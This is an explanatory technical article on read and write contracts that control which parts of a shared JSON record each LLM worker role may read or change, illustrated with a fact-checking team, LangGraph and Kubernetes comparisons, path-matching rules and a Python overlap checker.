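# Read and write contracts for LLM workers that share state

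## How workers that share state overwrite each other

A read and write contract is a rule for teams of programs built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind current chatbots and coding agents. It lists which parts of a shared record each role in the team may read and which parts it may change, and ordinary code blocks all other access. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states the idea in this form. The contract addresses a problem older than LLMs, which is that when several programs write to one record, one of them can erase what another has produced.

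A worker is one LLM call, or one agent making many calls, that does a defined part of a task. A role is a worker's job, such as extractor or verifier. Several workers can fill the same role, and each gets that role's permissions. Teams of such workers are now common. *CoAgent* (2026) lists as examples Claude Code's parallel sub-agents, the background agents of OpenAI Codex and Cursor, and Kimi's Agent Swarm, which coordinates up to a hundred agents on one task.

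In many systems, workers pass on their results by exchanging messages in plain language, which suits LLMs. Zhang and colleagues object that the message history grows with every turn, mixes facts with failed attempts and repairs, and leaves unclear which results are settled. The alternative is shared state, a structured record of the task that several workers read and change. A worker's view is the part of the shared state that it receives for one call.

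This arrangement descends from blackboard systems, in which independent programs coordinate through a common store instead of communicating directly. Zhang and colleagues cite Barbara Hayes-Roth's 1985 article *A Blackboard Architecture for Control* for the classical design, and several groups revived it for LLM workers in 2025. A common store makes every result available to the whole team, but it does not by itself determine whether an update is well formed, authorised or still current. Zhang and colleagues set out to solve this problem.

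### A fact-checking team

Take a team that checks a newspaper article about a bridge. The planner divides the work into steps. The collector searches for documents and stores passages from them. The extractor restates the article's assertions as separate claims, each short enough to check. The verifier compares a claim with the evidence and marks it "supported" or "refuted", and the writer turns the results into a report. Their shared state has this shape, with c7 as one claim among many:

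```json
{
  "task": "Check the article on the harbour bridge",
  "plan": ["find records of the opening", "check each date"],
  "evidence": ["City record: opened to traffic in 1933"],
  "claims": {
    "c7": { "text": "The bridge opened in 1931.", "status": "unverified" }
  },
  "report": ""
}
```

Two roles have business inside c7. The extractor supplies the text and the verifier supplies the status.

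The record is a document in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format that nests named members in objects and numbered elements in arrays. JSON Pointer is the standard notation for addressing one spot in such a document. A pointer starts at the top and names one level after each slash, so `/claims/c7/status` leads to "claims", then "c7", then "status". An address of this kind is called a state path. To cover every claim, a path uses braces in place of the identifier, as in `/claims/{id}/text` and `/claims/{id}/status`. Array elements are numbered from zero, so `/evidence/0` is the first passage. The path `/evidence/-` refers to the place after the last passage, and an empty pointer addresses the whole document.

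A worker proposes a change as a patch, a list of operations on state paths. Bryan and Nottingham (2013), in *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch*, define six operations:

| Operation | Effect | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| add | Inserts an array element or sets a member of an object | The old value, if the member already exists |
| replace | Puts a new value where one exists, and fails where none does | The old value |
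| remove | Deletes the value at the path | That value |
| move | Deletes a value at one path and adds it at another | The value at its old path, and any member already at the new one |
| copy | Adds a value from one path at another | Any member already at the new path |
| test | Compares a value with an expected one, and fails if they differ | Nothing |

Despite its name, JSON Patch's "add" operation can overwrite existing data. Adding to an array at "-" appends a value and leaves the other elements unchanged. But adding an object member that already exists replaces its value, and adding at the empty pointer replaces the entire document. The only operation that never changes the document is "test".

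Array positions also shift. Inserting a passage at `/evidence/0` raises the index of every existing passage by one, and removing a passage lowers the index of every passage after it. A worker that noted `/evidence/3` earlier may now reach a different passage at that path. The claims in the example have identifiers for this reason. The operations in a patch apply in order, each to the result of the one before. If any operation fails, the whole patch fails.

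### Overwriting in sequence and overwriting at once

The article dates the opening of the bridge to 1931, and the city record says 1933. The verifier compares the two and returns this patch:

```json
[{ "op": "replace", "path": "/claims/c7/status", "value": "refuted" }]
```

Some minutes later the collector stores another document, and the workflow calls the extractor again to bring the claims up to date. The extractor improves the wording of c7 and returns the claim complete:

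```json
[{ "op": "add", "path": "/claims/c7",
   "value": { "text": "The bridge opened to traffic in 1931.",
              "status": "unverified" } }]
```

Both patches are valid JSON Patch. The extractor's patch replaces the whole object at `/claims/c7`, which deletes the "refuted" verdict. No error occurs, and the new state doesn't show that there was ever a verdict. If the workflow calls the verifier again, it repeats the check and may get a different answer. If it goes straight to the writer, the report presents a refuted date as an open question. A patch that replaced only `/claims/c7/text` would have kept the verdict, but attached it to a sentence the verifier had never seen.

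A lost update is a change that disappears because another worker writes over it. The term comes from databases, where it usually describes transactions that overlap in time, but workers that run one after another can also lose updates.

Running workers at the same time can cause the same loss. Suppose the workflow starts the extractor and the verifier together, both receive c7 in its original wording, and both return the whole claim. The extractor finishes after eight seconds and stores its new text. The verifier finishes after twelve seconds and stores "refuted" with the old text, overwriting the extractor's rewording. If the verifier had finished first, the extractor would have overwritten its verdict.

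Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, uses the term "structural race condition" for cases where two agents read the same version of an item, each prepares a change, and both commit against that version with no fresh read after the first commit. With LLM workers, there is a lot of time for this to happen. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, divides an agent's operation into reading, generating and writing, and notes that generation takes seconds to minutes and that nothing locks the values the agent has read while it generates. Classical database theory assumes a much shorter, bounded interval between reading and writing.

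The two kinds of loss need different remedies, although the damage looks identical. When the extractor overwrote the verdict in sequence, it had read c7 after the verifier wrote, so its copy was current and a check for outdated versions would have passed the patch. Running the workers one at a time would not have helped either, since they already ran that way. A rule about who may change a status would have prevented the loss. But that rule cannot stop two verifiers working on the same claim at the same moment from overwriting each other, because both have permission to change its status.

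In a small experiment in Khan's *S-Bus*, four agents wrote concurrently to one shared key under last-write-wins, a policy in which the latest write replaces whatever was there. Silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials. Khan reports this result in one sentence without describing a method, and the section cited for it describes a different case study, in which no conflict arose. The result is still plausible because the policy hardly allows any other outcome. In a larger run, four agents attempted 40 contributions per trial to one shared item. Last-write-wins kept 10 of the 40 in all 480 trials, and Khan says the design fixes this number whatever the models write. The experiments therefore confirm how the policy behaves but don't show how often workers in real deployments collide.

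Evidence on that point is thin. *S-Bus* cites a study by Cemri and colleagues for the figure that consistency errors make up 23–31% of failures in LangGraph, a popular framework. But in the paper on concurrency anomalies, Khan writes that existing catalogues of multi-agent failures, including Cemri and colleagues' NeurIPS taxonomy, document a different class of failure, such as repeated steps and misaligned agents. Races are largely absent from them, Khan writes, because current benchmarks put little contention on shared state. The two statements are hard to reconcile, so the percentage is a poor basis for estimating lost updates. Firmer evidence comes from a single case, in which Khan reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance, with the project's own regression test for an open issue.

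### What current frameworks do by default

LangGraph, an open-source library from the company LangChain, handles the two kinds of overwriting differently. A LangGraph workflow is a graph whose nodes are functions that read the state and return updates to it. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, the library's current documentation, a run advances in super-steps. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, while sequential nodes run in separate ones. Each key of the state is a channel with its own update rule, which can be a reducer, a function that combines the current value with the new one, for instance by appending to a list. Without a reducer, the new value overwrites the old one.

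If two nodes return values for the same key in the same super-step and the key has no reducer, LangGraph stops with an error. LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* attributes this error to uncertainty about how to update the state. Writes in successive super-steps don't cause an error. For example, if a verifier node sets a value and an extractor node later returns another value for the same key, LangGraph overwrites the verifier's value with the extractor's.

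*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a LangGraph example in which parallel workers write to a channel without a reducer and one write silently overwrites the other. LangChain's documentation contradicts this for workers within one super-step, and it is the better authority on how the library behaves. Silent overwriting does happen across super-steps.

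Chen and colleagues gathered 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classed 783 as defects in workflow logic. One of their six categories, corrupted shared state, covers concurrent writes that nothing reconciles, reads that come before the write they depend on, and steps that accidentally share a mutable object. Roughly three quarters of all the defects are not visible in how the graph's nodes are connected. A lost update is a typical example, because a diagram shows that two nodes write to the same channel, but the channel's reducer determines whether one write erases the other.

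LangChain's *Build checklist for the Graph API* advises developers to add a reducer for any key that several nodes write. A reducer that appends works well for `/evidence`, where passages accumulate, but badly for a verdict, because appending "unverified" to "refuted" gives a list of two entries instead of one verdict. A custom reducer could do better, for example by merging claims by identifier and keeping the old status. But a LangGraph reducer receives only the current value and the update, so unless the update identifies its sender, the reducer can't accept a new status from the verifier and reject one from the extractor. A node can also bypass a merging reducer with LangGraph's Overwrite instruction.

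Channels are also coarse. Each corresponds to a key of the state object, so in the fact-checking team all claims would normally be in one channel, "claims". An extractor node that returns a new set of claims then replaces the whole collection, including verdicts on claims it did not work on. Splitting texts and statuses into separate channels makes accidental overwriting less likely, but every node can still write to both.

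LangGraph lets a developer give a node its own schema, which narrows what the node receives. LangChain's *Enhanced state management & retries in LangGraph Python* announced the feature, with keys private to one node or shared by a few. In an older LangChain guide, *How to pass private state between nodes*, two nodes exchange private data while a third has access only to the public state. But according to LangChain, a node may update any channel of the graph, even one that its own input schema leaves out. LangGraph's node schemas can therefore serve as the read lists in a contract, but not as the write lists.

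Other frameworks avoid part of the problem by sharing less. In Khan's comparison, Microsoft's AutoGen passes state between agents as messages, and CrewAI keeps it in memory local to each agent. Neither defines who owns shared, changeable state, so developers who add a common record must supply that rule themselves. Khan also notes that memory systems such as Letta and Mem0 are designed for a single writer per item and offer no transactions across agents. The single-writer design does not protect an item once a second worker starts writing to it.

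*CoAgent* sorts current practice into three approaches: running one agent at a time, dividing the writable state among the agents in advance, or giving each agent a copy and merging the copies at the end. Running one agent at a time does not protect the verdict on c7, and merging the copies still requires a choice between "refuted" and "unverified". Dividing the state in advance does protect the verdict, but only if different agents write a claim's text and its status.

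PatchBoard's contracts distinguish creating a claim from replacing one. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the extractor may append draft claims under `/claims/-`, and the verifier may replace `/claims/*/status`, where the asterisk stands for any claim. Their claims are in an array rather than an object with identifiers, but the same rule can apply to both: the extractor may create claims but may not replace existing ones. The validator is ordinary code that checks every patch, and only it can change the shared state. It would reject the extractor's patch to `/claims/c7`, so the claim's status would remain "refuted", as the verifier had set it.

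## Deciding which role owns which part of the state

The rule that protects the verdict on c7 depends on an earlier decision that a claim's status belongs to the verifier and its text to the extractor. In PatchBoard, an LLM called the Architect makes this decision. It runs once, at the start of a task, and produces the schema of the shared state and every role's contract. The validator then checks the form of the result, for example that every path in a contract exists in the schema. None of the checks that Zhang and colleagues list would reject contracts that let both the extractor and the verifier replace a claim's status, so dividing the state between roles needs its own method.

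### Agentic Redux and Role Derivation

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes an architecture called Agentic Redux, in which each agent receives a slice of the state and proposes changes to it. A component called the meta-agent has access to the whole state, and only it can make changes. It works out what the state would be after a proposed change, checks the result against a fixed list of rules, and commits the change if the new state satisfies all of them. It logs every decision, including refusals. The meta-agent doesn't need an LLM for this, and it does much the same job as PatchBoard's validator.

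Sterling's example is a team with a $100,000 budget, in which one agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000. Either purchase is acceptable alone, but together they total $105,000. If the agents commit their own changes, they can overspend, while a component that handles the proposals one at a time will refuse the second.

Sterling's procedure for choosing the agents' roles, Role Derivation, has five steps:

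1. List all the processes in the work.
2. For each process, list everything it needs to read or write. This list is the process's footprint.
3. Group the processes whose footprints substantially overlap.
4. Define a role for each group. Its footprint is the union of the group's footprints.
5. Check that no role touches state that its processes do not need. If one does, return to step 4 and define finer roles.

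Sterling takes the processes from an ontology, a human expert's formal description of the field of work, and has an LLM carry out the steps. The evidence is Sterling's own experience with seven problem domains, which Sterling calls a small sample. For a task as small as checking one article, a plain list of the steps can replace the ontology.

### The procedure on the fact-checking team

The fact-checking team has six processes:

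| Process | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the check | `/task` | `/plan` |
| Collect passages | `/task`, `/plan` | `/evidence/-` |
| Create a claim | `/task`, `/evidence` | a new `/claims/{id}` |
| Reword a claim | `/task`, `/evidence`, `/claims/{id}/text` | `/claims/{id}/text` |
| Judge a claim | `/evidence`, `/claims/{id}/text` | `/claims/{id}/status` |
| Write the report | `/task`, `/evidence`, `/claims` | `/report` |

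Sterling's footprints do not separate reading from writing, which leads to a bad grouping here. Judging a claim and writing the report both touch the evidence, the text and the status, and rewording also touches the evidence and the text. Taken literally, step 3 puts all three processes into one role, and step 4 lets that role change texts, verdicts and the report. Step 5 does not catch the mistake, because Sterling's formal definitions make a role's footprint the union of its processes' footprints. At least one of the role's processes therefore needs each path in the footprint, so the check always passes.

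The remedy for the first problem is to group processes by what they write, since two processes can read the same evidence without sharing a role. Only creating and rewording then belong together, and they form the extractor's role. The remedy for the second is to apply step 5 to each process separately and look for permissions that the role has but the process does not need. An extractor that is rewording a claim does not need permission to write a whole one, and having that permission let it erase the verdict on c7.

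One way to remove the surplus is to stop rewording claims. The extractor then only creates claims, so a better wording of c7 becomes a new claim, c12, whose `replaces` field contains "c7". The old claim keeps its text and verdict, but the verifier has to judge c12 from scratch. If the writer skips replaced claims, the report also has no verdict on either version until the verifier has judged c12.

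A worker allowed to write every field of a new claim could create one already marked "supported". In the division below, the extractor therefore supplies only the text and the `replaces` field, and the validator sets every new claim's status to "unverified".

| Path | Planner | Collector | Extractor | Verifier | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/task` | reads | reads | reads | | reads |
| `/plan` | replaces | reads | | | |
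| `/evidence` | | appends | reads | reads | reads |
| `/claims/{id}/text` | | | creates, reads | reads | reads |
| `/claims/{id}/replaces` | | | creates | | reads |
| `/claims/{id}/status` | | | | replaces | reads |
| `/report` | | | | | replaces |

No role changes `/task`. Every other row has exactly one role that writes.

### The choices behind the table

The table follows the single-writer rule, under which only one role may change each field. Roles then can't overwrite each other's work, and a wrong value can be traced to the role that wrote it. Khan tested separate and shared items in two experiments. In the first, four agents each wrote to their own item, and an LLM judge rated the outcome coherent in all 600 trials, with or without a check for outdated reads. In the second, four agents wrote to the same item, such as a patient record or an investment portfolio. With last-write-wins,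 the judge found contradictions in 77 of 90 trials. When agents retried their rejected writes, so that more contributions survived, it found contradictions in all 90. For example, one patch would set the share of equities at 65% and the next would set it at 60%.

The experiments used different tasks, a single model (GPT-4o-mini) and a judge that Khan had not validated against human raters for this purpose, so the difference between their results does not measure the benefit of single writers. But the second experiment suggests that saving every contribution helps little when the contributions are competing answers to the same question.

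Allowing only one role to write each field does not stop two workers in that role from making conflicting writes. Sterling's formal model avoids this by having exactly one agent per role. A team with several verifiers can instead assign each claim to one of them, so ownership depends on the item as well as the field. One of Sterling's roles works this way, giving an agent that tracks software patches access to one security vulnerability at a time.

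If a field seems to need several roles writing to it, it can be split so that each role has its own. For example, when two verifiers judge the same claim independently, they can write their votes to `/claims/c7/votes/v1` and `/claims/c7/votes/v2`, while another role reads the votes and sets the status. Separate fields also help when one role disagrees with another. A writer that doubts a verdict can't change it, but it could append an objection to `/claims/c7/objections` for the verifier to consider.

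In one PatchBoard example, a worker on a simulated household task proposed putting an apple on a dining table before the agent had walked there. The verifier marked the action as inadmissible and asked for a repair. The rejected action went only into the log, and the repair hint entered the shared state as a separate update. The next worker therefore had the correction without mistaking the failed proposal for something that had happened. However, separate fields make the state larger, and every reader has to know which one to rely on.

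The collector appends passages because they accumulate, while the verifier replaces a status because it should have only one current value. Zhang and colleagues protect existing entries by disabling removal by default for all but privileged roles. Appending is riskier than replacing when the workflow repeats a failed call. *CoAgent* points out that adding an entry twice creates two entries, whereas setting a field to a fixed value twice is harmless. Replacing a status removes the earlier verdict from the state, but the validator's log can preserve it.

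The last choice is how finely to divide the roles. Sterling prefers narrow roles because they limit the damage from one faulty LLM step, but calls this good practice rather than a logical requirement, since a single agent could do everything without conflicting with another agent.

However, dividing work finely does not always make it independent. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an LLM manager divided code repositories among LLM engineers, with instructions to keep their assignments apart. With up to four engineers, 91.4% of tasks covered a single file, but half of all tasks showed signs of depending on other work, and 21.7% of first-round tasks overlapped with another engineer's files. With up to eight engineers, the overlap rose to 35.1%, and runs with more overlap had more work rejected in review (a correlation of 0.78). These measures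 are indirect because they come from each task's declared scope and the manager's reviews, and they concern files, not fields in a record.

In one repository, the manager gave two closely linked files to the same engineer and scheduled the work that depended on them for later. In a shared record, fields that must change together should likewise belong to one role. If each verdict comes with a citation, the verifier should write both, because a new verdict beside an old citation would mislead the writer.

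### Ownership declared in advance or acquired by writing

The division above is declared before any worker runs, but a system can also assign ownership as workers write. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications on clusters of machines, stores descriptions of those applications as objects that both people and programs edit. The official documentation page *Server-Side Apply* describes a feature that records which manager last set each field, where a manager is a name the client sends with its request. If a second manager applies a different value, the server returns a conflict. The second manager can then force the change and take over the field, leave the field out of its request, or adopt the existing value and become a joint owner.

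This catches accidents, but it does not settle who may decide what. An ordinary update, unlike an "apply" request, never fails because of ownership and takes over any field it changes. The documentation strongly recommends that controllers, the programs that maintain objects automatically, always force their changes through when conflicts arise on objects they own and manage, since they may be unable to resolve the conflicts.

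If the fact-checking team used acquired ownership and the extractor created each claim with the status "unverified", the extractor would own every status, and the verifier would run into a conflict on its first verdict. The verifier could force the change, but the extractor could force its own value the next time it ran. Declared ownership works better for a field that records a decision because it stops even the first wrong write.

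Acquired ownership doesn't require anyone to foresee every field or participant, so it suits items that workers create as they go. If several writers drafted a long report, each could own the sections it had started. Acquired ownership also combines well with declared ownership. A declared rule could allow only writers to create sections, and an acquired rule could give each section to its creator.

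Someone must decide how small a part of the state one role can own. Kubernetes treats some lists as atomic, so that one manager owns the whole list, and others as maps whose entries have identifying keys and separate owners. In custom objects, lists are atomic unless the schema specifies otherwise. Making an atomic list or map divisible later is risky because the server cannot infer who owns the parts, and other managers can change them without a conflict. This risk is a reason for the fact-checking team to give claims identifiers and separate fields before the first run.

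### Write lists that are too wide or too narrow

A program that writes more than it needs to can overwrite another program's changes. This happened with Strimzi, software that runs the Apache Kafka messaging system on Kubernetes. In some clusters, another program automatically modified every resource, including Strimzi's. Strimzi would detect the change and rebuild the resource from its own specification, which overwrote the modification (Strimzi, 2026). This could cause a loop of updates and errors in other services. The project decided to support Server-Side Apply so that Strimzi could apply only the fields it is responsible for.

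With LLM workers, a write list that is too wide causes silent losses, as happened with the verdict on c7. Reviewers can look for these losses in the log of accepted patches, where any path written by two roles needs an explanation.

When a list is too narrow, the same role fails repeatedly at the same path, or it puts information where it doesn't belong, such as a remark inside a status. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the schema as a whole can block progress if it is too sparse and weakens the separation of roles if it is too permissive. When invalid patches pile up, PatchBoard's validator can trigger a retry or a repair, switch to another worker, or stop. A retry doesn't help if the patch was right and the list was wrong. The contracts don't change after the Architect sets them at the start, so someone has to correct them before the next run.

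A role with narrow access to the state can also be unable to judge its own proposals. One of Sterling's applications checks whether an Arizona health programme will pay for drug tests. A patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days is entitled to three detailed tests in 90 days. In Sterling's example, such a patient takes one detailed test, and three days later a simple test detects opioids. The clinic orders a second detailed test that day, but the programme does not cover it because the relapse has reduced the entitlement to one test in seven days. The billing agent can read the claim history but not the patient's current entitlement tier, so it may propose a claim that looks valid from the records it has. The meta-agent has access to all the records and must refuse the claim.

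Even a well-designed rule can block correct work if the recorded state is wrong. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) used computer-generated project episodes to test a gate that refuses actions that violate a task's recorded state. The gate helped when failures were frequent and the state was enough to identify them. It could do harm when the right action depended on a judgement that the state could not settle, and it refused correct actions when the state was wrong.

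Starting with narrow write lists is usually safer, because rejections are visible and permitted overwrites are not. The lists can then be widened where the log shows that sensible patches are repeatedly rejected.

### When nobody knows the writes in advance

*CoAgent* objects to dividing writes before a run because agents often plan during it. This objection is weaker for a structured record than for a codebase or a live system. Nobody knows in advance how many claims an article contains, but the verifier will need to change the status of each one, and the path `/claims/{id}/status` covers claims that don't exist yet.

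Sometimes even the kind of write a worker needs can't be anticipated. For example, the verifier may find that c7 contains two assertions, one true and one false, and should be split. One solution is to declare writes call by call. In *CoAgent*, every tool has designated parameters for the objects it reads and writes, so the system can determine what a call will affect when the agent makes it. But this declaration only identifies the target and doesn't establish whether the worker should be allowed to write to it.

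*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) suggests staged authorisation, in which an agent first receives enough access to explore, looks for a plan within its existing permissions, and asks for separate approval if it needs more. In the fact-checking team, the verifier could append a request to split c7, and the extractor could carry it out because it already has permission to create claims. If a permission list does have to change, someone with the authority to approve the change must do so. Zhou and Zhang stress that information can guide an agent's choices without granting permission, so an instruction in a retrieved passage to edit the report does not give the verifier permission to edit it.

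### Handing over ownership during a run

The Kubernetes documentation describes a handover that can go wrong. A user has set an application to run three copies and now wants an automatic scaler to manage that number. If the user deletes the field from their configuration before the scaler first writes to it, the field has no owner, and the server resets it to the default of one copy. To avoid this, the user can wait to delete the field until the scaler writes to it and a conflict appears, or can first apply the value under a temporary manager name, which owns the field until the scaler takes over. In both cases, the old owner gives up the field only after it has another owner.

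With declared contracts, the validator can switch a field's owner in a single step, so the field is never without one. But a call that started before the switch may submit its patch afterwards. For example, a human editor might take over c7 because the sources disagree, and then a patch might arrive from a verifier call that started a minute before the handover. Zhou and Zhang note that withdrawing a permission does not cancel a request that an agent has already submitted, and they recommend recording which version of a permission authorised each operation. The validator can record the contract's version when a call starts and refuse the patch if the verifier has since lost the field.

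Waiting for a natural break is simpler. In Liu and colleagues' system, the manager reviews the engineers' work at the end of each round and can then reassign failed tasks. Within a round, if the system rejects an engineer's write because the file has changed, it briefly gives that engineer sole ownership of the file so that two engineers don't keep invalidating each other's attempts.

Agentic Redux can assign a single decision to a person. When a rule requires human review, the meta-agent places the proposal in a queue. Sterling's model halts all other activity until the person has decided, so the decision applies to the current state. This pause suits a doctor deciding how to respond to a patient's relapse. A fact-checking team with hundreds of claims could freeze only claim c7 and let the other workers continue, provided the writer waits for the person's decision.

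## Writing the lists and checking them before the run

The division table settles which role writes each field, but a validator needs exact paths, the operations allowed on each, and a limit on the size of each role's view. The contracts for the extractor and the verifier could look like this:

```json
{
  "extractor": {
    "read": ["/task", "/evidence/**", "/claims/*/text"],
    "write": [
      { "path": "/claims/*", "ops": ["create"],
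        "members": ["text", "replaces"] }
    ],
    "view_limit": 4000
  },
  "verifier": {
    "read": ["/evidence/**", "/claims/*/text"],
    "write": [
      { "path": "/claims/*/status", "ops": ["replace"] }
    ],
    "view_limit": 4000
  }
}
```

The asterisk serves the same purpose as the braces in the division table. The `view_limit` caps how many characters of state a worker receives in one call. PatchBoard's contracts include such a limit, and Zhang and colleagues tried setting it to 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 characters.

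JSON Patch has no "create" operation, and its "add" can overwrite an existing value, so the validator accepts an "add" under a `create` entry only if nothing exists at the path. The collector's entry for `/evidence/-` would have the operation `append`, which allows an "add" only at the end of an array.

Vault, a system for storing passwords and other secrets, has separate permissions for creating and updating data. But according to HashiCorp's *Policies* documentation, very few parts of Vault distinguish the two, so most operations need both. Similarly, writing `create` in a contract has no effect if the validator treats every "add" the same way.

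The `members` list stops the extractor from creating a claim that is already marked "supported". Vault has a similar list of allowed parameters and refuses any parameter not on it. HashiCorp warns that such rules apply only to values included in the request, not to defaults. For example, a policy can forbid setting `no_store` to false, but a request that omits `no_store` still succeeds, even if the default is false. In the fact-checking team, the validator supplies the status of each new claim, so a badly chosen default could mark every new claim "supported" without any worker breaking its contract.

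The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for more detailed declarations, in which each action states its read set, write set, assumptions, version dependencies, verifier obligations and conflict policy. Some of these change from call to call, such as the version of c7 that a verifier has read, so they belong in the patch rather than the role's contract.

### How a path matches an entry

Zhang and colleagues give examples of paths in contracts but no full set of matching rules. The contract above needs these:

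- The validator refuses any operation that no entry allows.
- An entry and a path match only if they have the same number of segments (the parts between slashes) and every segment matches.
- An ordinary segment matches only the identical name.
- `*` matches exactly one segment, whatever its name or number, except `-`.
- `-` matches only `-`, the append position of an array.
- `**` may appear only at the end of an entry. It matches any number of further segments, including none.

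| Entry | Matches | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| `/plan` | `/plan` | `/plan/0`, `/planner` |
| `/claims/*/status` | `/claims/c7/status` | `/claims/c7`, `/claims/c7/status/0` |
| `/evidence/-` | `/evidence/-` | `/evidence/0` |
| `/evidence/**` | `/evidence`, `/evidence/3` | `/evidence_old` |

Comparing whole path segments avoids the common mistake of letting a prefix match unintended paths. In Vault, an asterisk at the end of a policy path matches any continuation of the text, so `secret/foo*` also covers `secret/foobar`. If a validator checked only whether a path began with `/claims/c1`, the verifier assigned to claim c1 could also change claims c10 through c19.

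A role that may replace an object can change everything inside it, because the new value includes all the fields. Firebase's *Learn the core syntax of the Realtime Database Security Rules language* describes a rule language for a database that is also one large JSON tree. In that language, a grant at one path covers everything below it, and a rule further down cannot withdraw access. Vault allows exceptions, such as a broad grant on `secret/*` with a refusal for `secret/super-secret`, and therefore has five criteria for deciding which of two matching paths takes priority. The contracts here contain only grants, so the order of entries doesn't matter, and a new entry can only widen a role's access.

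The matcher has to be separate code because these entries are not JSON Pointers. Bryan, Zyp and Nottingham (2013), in *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Pointer*, define no wildcards, so a standard library given `/claims/*/status` looks for a claim named "*". Their rules contain several other traps:

- The hyphen means "after the last element" only in arrays. The team's claims are in an object, so an "add" at PatchBoard's path `/claims/-` would create a claim named "-", and the next such "add" would replace it.
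- A single slash addresses a member with an empty name, not the whole document.
- A slash inside a name appears as `~1` and a tilde as `~0`. The validator must split the path at its slashes first and then decode each segment, `~1` before `~0`. If it decodes first, a slash in a name looks like an extra level.

A schema that requires every claim identifier to be the letter "c" followed by digits prevents most of these problems.

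The "move" and "copy" operations need extra care because they have a second path, `from`. A move deletes the value at `from`, so the role needs permission to remove it. A copy could transfer a field that the role can't read into one that it can. PatchBoard avoids both problems by limiting ordinary workers to "add", "replace" and "test". The "test" operation should also require read permission, because a worker could use it to check guesses at a hidden value against the validator's response.

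### Array positions and identifiers

A patch can have a valid, authorised path and still change the wrong item in an array, because removing an item shifts the positions of those after it. Suppose the claims were in an array and a privileged role removed `/claims/1` while a verifier was judging `/claims/3`. The verifier would then write its verdict to the claim after the one it had judged. The contract would not prevent this, because `/claims/*/status` covers both claims.

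Because PatchBoard disables removal by default, positions stay fixed as long as workers add claims only at the end. If a system has to keep an array whose elements move, each element can contain its own identifier, and the patch can check it first:

```json
[{ "op": "test", "path": "/claims/3/id", "value": "c7" },
 { "op": "replace", "path": "/claims/3/status", "value": "refuted" }]
```

If c7 has moved, the test fails, and so does the whole patch. If claims are stored in an object keyed by identifier, `/claims/c7/status` can't refer to a different claim unless someone reuses the identifier. HashiCorp similarly recommends IDs over names in Vault policies that insert a user's identity into a path, since names can change and later be given to someone else. The fact-checking team's evidence can remain an array because the team's roles can only append to it.

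### PatchBoard's blueprint

A person can write contracts for five roles by hand. In PatchBoard, the Architect writes new ones for each task, in a document called the blueprint. The blueprint also contains the schema, each worker's instructions, constraints on the format of its patches, and the workflow rules. Each workflow rule has a trigger, a condition and an action. For example, a new source can start an extractor, and a new unverified claim can start a verifier.

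Writing the blueprint uses a small share of the tokens, the units of text by which LLM providers measure usage. In one household task for which Zhang and colleagues broke down token usage, the Architect used 2,800 of the 40,300 tokens.

Before any worker runs, the validator compares the blueprint with a meta-schema, a fixed, hand-written description of what every blueprint must look like. In the pseudocode that Zhang and colleagues published, a blueprint that fails this check ends the run. The check covers form only, so it would treat mistakes in the fact-checking team's blueprint as follows:

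| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| A workflow rule starts a worker called "checker", which the blueprint does not declare | Rejected |
| The verifier may replace `/claims/*/verdict`, but the schema calls the field "status" | Rejected |
| A worker's view has no size limit | Rejected |
| A worker's view has a limit of ten million characters | Accepted |
| The extractor may also replace `/claims/*/status` | Accepted |
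| Each new claim starts the extractor, which adds another claim | Accepted |

Zhang and colleagues say that PatchBoard's guarantees depend on a valid blueprint and a correct validator. A blueprint only needs the right form to count as valid. If the Architect allows the extractor to replace statuses, the validator will accept a patch that does so and log it as authorised. Generated schemas did better than fixed ones in their experiments, which measured success and cost on household tasks but not whether the Architect had assigned permissions sensibly.

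### Finding overlapping grants

A short program can find grants that let two roles write to the same place. This version, in Python, works on the contracts as written above:

```python
from itertools import combinations

OPEN = {"*", "**", "-"}

def affected(entry):
    if entry["ops"] == ["create"] and "members" in entry:
        return [entry["path"] + "/" + m for m in entry["members"]]
    return [entry["path"]]

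def meet(p, q):
    pairs = zip(p.split("/")[1:], q.split("/")[1:])
    return all(a == b or a in OPEN or b in OPEN for a, b in pairs)

def overlaps(roles):
    paths = [(role, path) for role, contract in roles.items()
             for entry in contract["write"]
             for path in affected(entry)]
    return [(a, b) for a, b in combinations(paths, 2)
            if a[0] != b[0] and meet(a[1], b[1])]
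```

The function `affected` lists the paths that an entry can change. `meet` compares two paths segment by segment and stops at the end of the shorter one. If all the compared segments match, either the paths address the same field or one addresses a parent of the other. `overlaps` applies this test to every pair of paths that belong to different roles.

| Extractor's write entry | Comparison with the verifier's `/claims/*/status` | Result |
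|---|---|---|
| Create `/claims/*` with `text` and `replaces` | Neither `text` nor `replaces` agrees with `status` | No overlap |
| Replace `/claims/*/status` | All three segments agree | Same field |
| Replace `/claims/*` | Both segments agree, and the extractor's path ends | Parent of the verifier's field |

The last row is the kind of permission that caused c7 to lose its verdict. A program that looked only for identical paths would miss it, since `/claims/*` and `/claims/*/status` are different strings. Once the extractor's entry is split by member, the team's roles have six paths in total. The checking program makes 14 comparisons and finds no overlap.

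Splitting an entry by member is safe only when the role may create objects but not replace them. If the extractor could replace a whole claim with an object containing only `text` and `replaces`, it could delete the claim's status without naming that field. The program therefore keeps the full path for any entry that allows more than creation.

The append position counts as open because an appended element gets a numeric index. Another role allowed to replace `/evidence/*` could therefore overwrite a passage the collector added at `/evidence/-`. Treating the position as open can cause false alarms, but a reviewer can dismiss them quickly.

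An overlap is not always a mistake. For example, two roles may both append to a list of objections. The reviewer has to decide whether either role could erase something the other needs. The program can't detect conflicts between two workers in the same role, because they share a contract.

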